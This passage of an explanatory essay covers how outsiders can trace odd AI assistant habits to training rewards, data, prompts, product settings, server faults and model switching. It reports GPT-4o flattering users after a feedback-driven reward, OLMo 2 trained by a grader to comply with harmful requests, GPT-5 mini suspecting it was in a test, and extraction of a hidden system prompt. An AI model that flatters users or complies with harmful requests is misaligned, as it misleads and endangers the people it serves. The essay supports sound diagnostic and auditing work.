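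OpenAI also describes how the habit could persist without the reward. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns by imitation. If some of those replies mention goblins, the next model copies them and writes replies that mention goblins more often, which can become examples in turn. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

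Later events fit this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. By then the habit evidently no longer depended on the prompt under which OpenAI had rewarded it.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it did both together, a drop in mentions of goblins would not show which change had worked. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so in Codex the company relied on a line in the prompt. It also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so any user can run a small ablation on a commercial product.

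Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) recounts that users found the ban in Codex before OpenAI explained it. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* describes a check by LMArena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena also saw more goblins, gremlins and trolls from GPT-5.5, although it had no instruction about creatures. According to Exame, the rise was strongest when the model's longer reasoning mode was off. Outsiders therefore had good evidence that the habit was in the model and not only in one product's instructions. Nothing in that evidence pointed to a personality setting that OpenAI had retired in March.

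| What OpenAI did | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|
| Counted "goblin" in replies before and after GPT-5.1 | Partly, by sending the same questions to both models while both are available |
| Compared personality settings | Partly, by asking the same questions under each setting, but without knowing each one's share of traffic |
| Compared reward scores for replies to the same task | No, the scores are private |
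| Measured the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | No, outsiders can compare only released models |
| Searched the fine-tuning data | No, the data are private |
| Ran Codex without the lines about goblins | Yes, with the published command |

### The flattery of April 2025

GPT-4o began to flatter its users after an update in April, but its name stayed the same. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in under a year, each with new post-training. It did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. An unchanged name is therefore weak evidence that a model is unchanged, and a sudden new habit may come from new training rather than an edited prompt.

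OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably favoured agreeable replies just as the main signal lost influence. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

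An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank reply 5 and the flattering reply 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training begins to favour flattery even though each signal scores replies as before. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

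Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one, and these users seemed to like the new version. None of the pre-release tests measured flattery. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided to rely on the automated and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

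The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in a test that counts those clicks.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It patched the system prompt that night, so a user could have noticed an improvement on Monday morning, before OpenAI had restored the old model.

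The best evidence about the cause is that restoring the old weights brought back more balanced replies, which places the fault in the update. The rollback can't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew them all together. The company does not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time. Its case against the thumbs signal is plausible, but weaker than its case against the Nerdy reward, where it compared the scores directly.

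OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. Such tests catch faults that someone has thought to measure. Half a year later, a habit of mentioning goblins got through because nobody was measuring how often creatures came up.

### Tracing a habit when the training data are open

Researchers outside a company can trace a habit to its source if the developer publishes the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the training data for Tülu 3, a model it made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered questions about language with computer code, and they used a tool called TURF to find out why.

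TURF first uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of each training question, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of each training answer. Software then sorts the descriptions of the questions, about 9.4 million for some 940,000 questions, into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. When Tülu 3 gives a bad answer, one model describes that answer without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks out the features that make it bad. In this case the feature was extensive code.

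TURF next finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers closest to this feature and counts the kinds of question those answers responded to. It then checks which kind matches the question that prompted the unexplained behaviour. Here, 831 of the 1,000 answers were to questions in very formal, elaborate language. The word "elucidate" alone appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 had apparently learned to treat "elucidate" as a sign that the user wants code.

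TURF uses raw counts, which show only correlation, so a type of question that is common throughout the data could rank first without having caused the habit. Showing causation requires changing the data and training again, which Murray and colleagues did for another habit. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denied that he had. The researchers suspected about 250 training examples that correct false questions of the same form, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. They trained models with different numbers of these examples, and added examples in which the question named the right inventor and the model simply answered. Using fewer corrections or more true cases made the false denials rarer, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false questions.

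Such habits can look like a drop in ability. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. Many answers in that dataset use a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 does not have when it answers users. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made the model write code for this tool 50% more often and invent the results, which lowered its accuracy. A user who started pasting formulas from a textbook might think the model had got worse.

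Murray and colleagues traced habits only to fine-tuning examples, and only in exchanges of one question and one answer. The later stages of Tülu 3's training strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally persisted. They found odd behaviour in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by questioning the models, but did not trace any of it to training data, even though three of the six authors list Anthropic as their affiliation.

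In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a more dangerous habit in OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2. It usually refuses harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless condition such as "no more than 50 words". The version before the last stage of training almost never did this. That stage used 378,341 pairs of replies and trained the model towards the preferred reply in each pair and away from the other. Another AI model, GPT-4o, had graded the replies to decide which was preferred.

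The method compares a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri ran a harmful and a harmless reply to the same request through the earlier version of OLMo 2 and subtracted one reply's average activations from the other's. They averaged this difference over 150 requests to get a direction that represents the bad behaviour. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected replies in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their direction matched that of the behaviour. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The grader's preferences had in effect trained the model to comply, which nobody had intended.

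They then retrained the model several times on altered data. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful replies from 7.63% to 2.86%, a reduction of 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping which reply was preferred cut the rate to 1.66%, a reduction of 78%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate, to 4.96%, which is nearly half the improvement from swapping the top pairs. Removing random pairs made much less difference, so the 63% reduction is better evidence that the method works.

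Ranking all the pairs this way cost about $30 of computing time, compared with $320 for an established method and $500 for having a language model rate every reply. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, so the cheaper method is best suited to removing many pairs. Xiao and Aranguri tested one type of behaviour in one family of models. Their method also needs the training data, an earlier version of the model and the means to retrain it, which nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has for Claude or ChatGPT.

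In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose building tracing into the model. They give each training example a tag that names its dataset, and teach the model to print the tag whenever a prompt opens with a special marker. Without the marker, the model answers normally. In tests with two small models and five datasets, the tag was right about 96% of the time. A separate classifier trained to recognise the datasets scored slightly higher, at about 98%.

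A correct tag may show only that the model recognised the subject, because the test questions came from the same five datasets, which cover subjects as different as medical advice and fictional authors. If a goblin appeared in an answer about databases, the model might well name a dataset about databases, although the goblin came from a reward for playful writing. Mo and colleagues also intend the marker for developers, so users would benefit only if a company chose to share it.

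### What specifications and system cards can show

For commercial assistants, outsiders must rely on the documents that developers publish about training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution state aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Spec as an outline of what OpenAI aspires for the model to do. He compared the revision of autumn 2026 with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Odd habits are often a matter of degree, so such examples do little to show whether OpenAI wanted them.

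Suppose an assistant adds "but I could be mistaken" to every answer, even when asked for the boiling point of water. If the developer's specification asks for honesty about uncertainty, the developer has probably trained for it, and the habit may be an exaggerated result of that training. This is a reasonable guess, but the specification can't show whether the exaggeration came from a badly balanced dataset, an overweighted reward or something else.

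System cards describe what a developer did and observed, which makes them better evidence than a statement of aims, but their descriptions of training data are usually brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data that Anthropic generated. The training methods include human feedback, feedback based on written principles, and "the training of selected character traits". Willison (2025), in *System Card*, calls the passage on data the "expected vague description". The card contains no training data that a reader could search to find out why Claude overuses a word.

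Cards are more informative when the developer has investigated a particular fault. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes wrote as if it had instructions to protect a chicken producer called Jones Foods, which came from a fictional scenario that researchers had used to test an older Claude model. Anthropic believes the cause was about 150,000 published transcripts of those tests, which had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. The model had learned to fill in the missing instructions. Further training on prompts from the tests, with normal answers, removed most of the behaviour. The invented company name made this habit much easier to trace than a tone of voice would be.

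The cause can also be something missing from the data. Early versions of Opus 4 followed clearly harmful system prompts too readily, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the whole cause, because fixing the behaviour took several other changes to training. An outsider could hardly have guessed this, since even a complete list of the data used would not have shown what Anthropic had meant to include.

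The same card reports another behaviour without naming a cause. When Anthropic let two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other freely, the conversations drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and often ended in short mystical phrases and emojis. One transcript contains 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including harmful ones. Anthropic says it arose "without intentional training for such behaviors" and had also appeared in other Claude models. That statement rules out a deliberate aim, but any of the training data or rewards could still be responsible.

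Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an outside explanation. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the model filled in the rest of the character as "kind of a hippie", with a slight leaning towards spiritual talk. In an ordinary chat, the user's questions keep this leaning in check. When two copies of Claude talk, each reply becomes the input for the next, and the leaning builds up. If it grew by 10% with every turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

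The blog calls this "just a theory", but it explains why Claude doesn't turn mystical when people ask it about flatworms. Anyone with API access could test the part about accumulation by letting two copies talk and measuring how far the subject shifts with each turn. Only Anthropic could test the claim about the character's origin, because that would require training Claude again with different character traits.

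## Differences between products, settings and software faults

Users can put the same question to Claude in the web app, in Claude Code and through the API. The weights are the same each time, so if a habit appears in one place but not another, something in the product around the model probably causes it or brings it out.

### Comparing the app, the coding tool and the API

Suppose Claude ends every recipe in the web app with a warning about sharp knives. A user repeatedly sends the same request through the API, without a system prompt, and gets no warnings. She then adds Anthropic's published prompt to the API request. If the warnings come back, a line in that prompt is the likely cause, and she can look for it by deleting lines until the warnings stop. If they don't come back, the cause may be a part of the app that Anthropic doesn't publish, such as feature blocks or reminders, or her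 own memory and settings.

Comparing a request sent through the app with the same request sent outside it shows the effect of the whole app, including hidden parts that a search of the published prompt would miss. No other test available to an ordinary user rules out as many possible causes at once. Both requests need the same model version, effort setting and wording, and each should start a new conversation.

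| Where the behaviour appears | Where to look first | What could mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| In the app and through the API | The weights | Hidden text or a server fault on both routes |
| In the app only | The app's prompt, memory, settings or harness | A lower effort setting or a shorter conversation in the API test |
| Through the API only | The weights, with an app prompt that holds the habit back | Long prompts weaken some trained habits whatever they contain |
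| In the coding tool only | The tool's prompt, effort setting or handling of history | The tool may have passed part of the job to a smaller model |

The test works best if the API gives access to the model alone, which it doesn't always do. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, August 2025) describes sending GPT-5 just the words "current date" through OpenAI's API. The model answered with the correct date. The weights cannot contain today's date, so OpenAI's software must have supplied it. Willison then added his own system prompt, "speak french", and got the same date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the hidden text.

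Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to print what looked like the rest of that text. The text set a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means the shortest answer that meets the request. Willison could not confirm the wording, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting without mentioning the number, it answered "about 3/10". A developer's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *TO OPENAI*, gives an opening that partly matches Hughes's version, then advice to avoid heavy formatting, such as tables, unless the user asks for it. The two texts differ in other places, so neither is a reliable copy of the whole.

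If the text is roughly right, it could reverse the conclusion of a comparison. A user who found more tables in ChatGPT than through the API might conclude that ChatGPT's prompt tells the model to use tables, when in fact the API's hidden prompt discourages them. The date alone can also disrupt an experiment. Andon Labs, which tests models in simulated situations, reports in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that GPT-5 mini detected a conflict between the simulation's date in August 2026 and its "system date" of 17 September 2025. The model then inferred that it might be in a simulation, which may change how a model behaves.

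Asking an assistant for the date is a quick way to check for hidden text. If it answers correctly without web search, the developer has added such text. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that there is none, because hidden instructions don't always include the date.

### Three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code shows how much a puzzled user could have learned by comparing it with the API. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, gives dates for the three causes of that spring's complaints.

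| Change in Claude Code | In force | Models | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

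Anthropic lowered the default effort on purpose, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Claude Code explained the new default in a dialog, and users could switch back with a command, although most didn't. To anyone who missed or forgot the dialog, the tool had just got worse, and searching the published system prompts would not have helped them find out why.

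OpenAI had a similar accident a few weeks earlier. On 10 January it shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Until then, users who selected Extended got less thinking time under the same label.

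The caching fault in Claude Code was harder to spot. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so the reasons for an edit are available to the model on later turns. It also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the servers must process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to make that restart cheaper by removing old reasoning once, but a bug repeated the removal on every later turn of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning.

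Suppose a programmer spends the morning with Claude on a failing test, and Claude works out that it must not edit one file because a script regenerates it. After the programmer's lunch break, Claude can still see which edits it made but not the reasoning behind them, so it edits that file. The missing reasoning also meant that the input no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected. Users had reported the forgetfulness and the faster usage as separate problems.

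Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first. An internal experiment with message queues interfered, and a change to how the program displayed thinking hid the fault in most command-line sessions. Too few staff were using exactly the version that customers had. The fault also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) describes such sessions as an ordinary part of his work. He had 11 of them open at the time and guessed that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

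The word limits capped the model's text at 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added them because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, and several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the best causal evidence in the postmortem, though it comes from a single test, and Anthropic says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. The result for Opus 4.6 matters because the limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched models that day also got a new prompt and could easily have blamed the model.

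The dates explain why the episode felt like one long decline. Two changes were active at once from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April for people who had installed the fix. A user who kept effort on high and always worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who accepted the default and left sessions open overnight would have had trouble from early March, with new symptoms at the end of the month. The two would have disagreed about when the problem began and what it looked like. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

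The API itself was not affected, but Claude Code reaches the model through it and passed along both the effort setting and the request to clear old reasoning. A programmer who sent the same settings would have got the same poor results. A user who sent the same task through the API in late March, at high effort, should have got work as good as February's. That result would have ruled out new weights and pointed to Claude Code, but not to a particular part of it. Repeating the task in Claude Code, once at high effort and once in a new session, would have helped to find the part at fault.

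Some users supported their complaints with data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings are consistent with the lower effort and the lost reasoning, but Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in her report.

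Other complaints remain unresolved. Reddit users reported that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. This is visible only in detailed logs, and the postmortem doesn't discuss it. Another user said the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after 20 April, and wrote a script that intervened before every edit to counter their effects. InfoQ takes the better results that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because extra checks before each edit could improve the work whatever the prompt contained.

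### Server faults in August and September 2025

The API would have been a poor control in August and early September 2025, because it was giving bad replies along with Anthropic's other products. Anthropic had not retrained the models or edited their prompts. It traced the bad replies to three faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each fault.

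From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

Such small shares of requests could affect so many users because people send a lot of messages. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 of them would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad reply. The actual errors were not independent, because routing was "sticky" and a user who had landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. One person could therefore get many bad replies while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

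On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The models then occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault was in how the software picks the next token. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software chooses among the most likely ones. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find these, but under some conditions it left out the most likely token. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" could be left out. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had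 fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

For these faults, the useful comparison was between companies that serve the same model. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and neither of the TPU faults affected their platforms. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A programmer who sent the same prompts to Anthropic and Google at the end of August would have had a fair chance of seeing a difference. Comparing Claude's app with Anthropic's API could not have shown that difference.

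Anthropic was slow to find the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's tests missed them. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. The full account followed on 17 September.

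The company says in that account that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. In April 2026 Anthropic similarly wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That statement is compatible with users having just spent a month on medium effort, because effort is a product setting and the model itself had not changed. Those users may still have found the statement hard to accept. A promise about the model doesn't cover everything that affects the quality of replies.

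### Switching to a different model

Sometimes the user gets a different model. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked.

Users noticed the switching at the end of that month. With each reply, ChatGPT's server sends data that the app does not normally display, including the name of the model that answered. On 27 September someone reported on X that this data named "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. The next day a pseudonymous user published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), which covers 48 exchanges from tests by someone who called the assistant "Nexus". The ordinary GPT-5 answered the message "Distil that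 last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

The label in the data is strong evidence that ChatGPT had switched models, much stronger than an impression that the tone had changed. The evidence about what triggered the switch is weaker. Lex concludes that any emotional or personal language could do it, but these two messages differ in both the praise and the name, and may have come at different points in a conversation. All the exchanges come from one person's tests, but they do show that messages without any sign of distress could trigger the switch, which the announcement of 2 September gave no reason to expect.

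OpenAI responded on 28 September in a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley said that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics covered more than the acute distress described in the first announcement. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that users could not turn the switching off.

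One paying user described something different from Turley's account. In a forum post, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, the user complained that ChatGPT switched models after a long discussion and then stayed on the restricted one whatever the topic. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to the routing test, while the user suspected a bug. Both could be right, or the system could have been assessing each new message together with the earlier sensitive ones, so that every message triggered another switch.

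On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its quick chat model, and began sending sensitive conversations there instead if the user had chosen automatic selection or a model without extended reasoning. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* announced the end of automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, but added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The note doesn't specify which topics trigger these switches or which model takes over.

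ChatGPT also changes models for reasons unrelated to safety. Since July 2026, it has switched people who use up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant to a smaller model that does not appear in the menu. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, existing conversations continued on newer ones, so a user who reopened an old chat could get answers from a different model.

Anthropic handles a similar switch more openly. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects go to an Opus model instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice appears in the conversation and a label on the reply. After a switch, the model menu stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Users can turn switching off, and a blocked request then pauses the chat. The API switches models only if the programmer sets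 this up. If an app answers a virology question in a different style from the API, it may be using another model, and Anthropic's label would show this.

### Testing which model is behind an API

When there is no label, a user can still compare the replies statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for doing this with an endpoint, the address where a program sends its requests for a model. Many companies rent out Meta's open Llama models, for example, and a company can save money through quantization, which means storing the model's weights with fewer digits. The customer then gets slightly different replies under the same model name.

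The test collects several replies to each of a set of prompts, both from the endpoint and from a reference copy of the model. A single reply proves nothing, because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random. The test therefore compares the two collections. For any two replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then works out

distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between them).

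Suppose the replies are 50 tokens long, and two replies from the same source match in 20 places on average. If replies from different sources also match in 20 places, the distance is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match in only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and count how often those groups are at least as far apart.

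With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking about three times in four (median power 77.4%), with a false alarm rate of 5%. It did better at detecting when one model had replaced another, except when both were closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 did not match Meta's weights. Each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

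A failed test doesn't show that an endpoint is worse, because the statistical distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks, and a harmless difference in software can also change the replies. A pass doesn't guarantee much either, as *Real Money, Fake Models*, discussed below, shows with the same test. Claude and GPT are also harder to check because their weights are private and there is no independent reference copy.

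Researchers have therefore audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access, against the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three such services. At one of them, the model sold as GPT-5 gave measurably different answers to mathematics and science questions than the official model did. According to the paper, a pass covers only the samples in the test and does not certify that the service is faithful.

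*KBF* (2026) detects model substitution by testing facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model may reliably recall one obscure number but get the next wrong, and this pattern differs between models. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, with no false alarms, and changes to the software around the model did not disrupt it. In the real market, 7 of 28 shadow endpoints were inconsistent with the model they named. Most of the 7 were sold as expensive Claude models, so a buyer who thinks Claude has become stupid may have been using a different model.

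Other tests use very short answers or detect subtler changes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each model picks some numbers more often than others, so many one-token answers together can identify it cheaply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models, and notes earlier findings that a provider can evade audits by substituting another model only some of the time.

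*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many queries an auditor needs to detect such mixing. With one small model and a well-chosen question, the audit flagged 42% of replies from the version with 4-bit weights. If a tenth of requests went to that version, about 4.2% of all replies would be correctly flagged, and the paper's formula gives a budget of roughly 72 queries. With a poorly chosen question, the detection rate fell to 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The audit did not detect small changes in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens.

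These limits matter for faults like those of 2025. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a test with 250 replies would have included about two bad ones, far too few to stand out. In the worst hour there would have been about 40. The tests also work much better on an API than on a chat app, where hidden instructions and memory change the replies even if the model is the right one. An ordinary programmer may get the most from the tests by saving replies from an endpoint while it works well and comparing later ones with them. If the two sets differ, something about the endpoint has changed, though the programmer still won't know what.

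### Memory, personality and the swearing of August 2026

Memory, custom instructions and style settings can cause odd behaviour that only one user sees. Since July 2026, subscribers on most paid plans have been able to save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions, up from 1,500, and they may forget some of what they wrote.

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to help with a eulogy for his father, and the app saves a note about the death. Three months later, ChatGPT answers his question about a spreadsheet in an unusually gentle tone. No published document could explain this, and none of his colleagues would see it in their own chats.

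Since late August 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether a temporary chat draws on their memory, custom instructions and plugins. By default it does not. The man can ask about the spreadsheet in two temporary chats, one personalised and one not. If only the personalised one is gentle, the cause is probably in his own data. He should check his style and tone setting separately, because OpenAI's announcement of the option doesn't mention it.

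Personal data can also affect routing. The safety checks on Claude Fable read memory, files and search results as well as the latest message, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. OpenAI described plans in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) to estimate users' ages and to give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it could not estimate confidently. An adult given that version would meet refusals that other adults don't.

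A personality setting can change even if the user leaves it alone. In January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. If many people notice a new tone in the same week, a shared change like this is a more likely cause than what the assistant remembers about any one user.

The reports of swearing in August 2026 raise this choice. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, Graham Barlow describes a casual chat about the series *Jujutsu Kaisen* in which ChatGPT used the f-word to stress how awful a character's actions were. Barlow had written "God damn" earlier but had not used the f-word. His colleagues had noticed the same thing, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. According to the headline, he thinks he has found the reason.

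The reports make a cause peculiar to Barlow's account less likely, but they don't test any explanation. At about the right time, on 6 August, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. It didn't change Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and for coding. OpenAI advertised more reliable facts and more focused answers, and its notes for that month don't mention swearing. The update could have made the model more likely to swear, or to copy a user's tone. It's also possible that ChatGPT had always sworn now and then with people who write "God damn", and that a few striking examples got attention at once.

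These explanations predict different results. If ChatGPT was copying Barlow's tone, it should swear less in a temporary chat with the same messages but without "God damn". If ChatGPT's memory of him or his custom instructions were responsible, it should swear less in any chat that is not personalised. Testing whether the update was responsible is harder because it requires replies that ChatGPT gave to the same messages before 6 August, and few people save replies without a reason.

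## What the assistant says about itself

Most people who get a strange reply ask the assistant to explain it rather than run tests like these. If Barlow had asked ChatGPT why it swore, it might well have answered that it was matching his casual tone. That could be true, but ChatGPT could have given the same answer if the August update had caused the swearing, so asking would not have helped him choose between the explanations.

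### What an answer can rest on

Some of an assistant's answers about itself come from text in its input. In May 2025 Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, and it answered only that it was Claude, an assistant created by Anthropic. The app's system prompt contained the model's full name, so the app could give a more precise answer. A user can check such an answer against the published text, or change the text and see whether the answer changes.

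Other answers rest on information the assistant learned in training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own design. Such an answer may be correct, but it may also describe an older model or repeat false claims people have written about the assistant, and outsiders cannot look up the learned information in the model's weights.

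If neither the input nor training supplies the answer, the model will often produce a plausible guess. This is confabulation, an account of one's own workings that is not based on access to them. People do it too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A confabulated answer is hard to spot because it reads just like one based on the input or training.

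The system prompt can also shape what an assistant says about itself. The Claude 4 prompt instructed Claude to treat innocuous questions about its preferences or experiences as hypothetical, without saying so. If Claude said it loved crosswords, this instruction would explain the answer at least as well as a real preference would.

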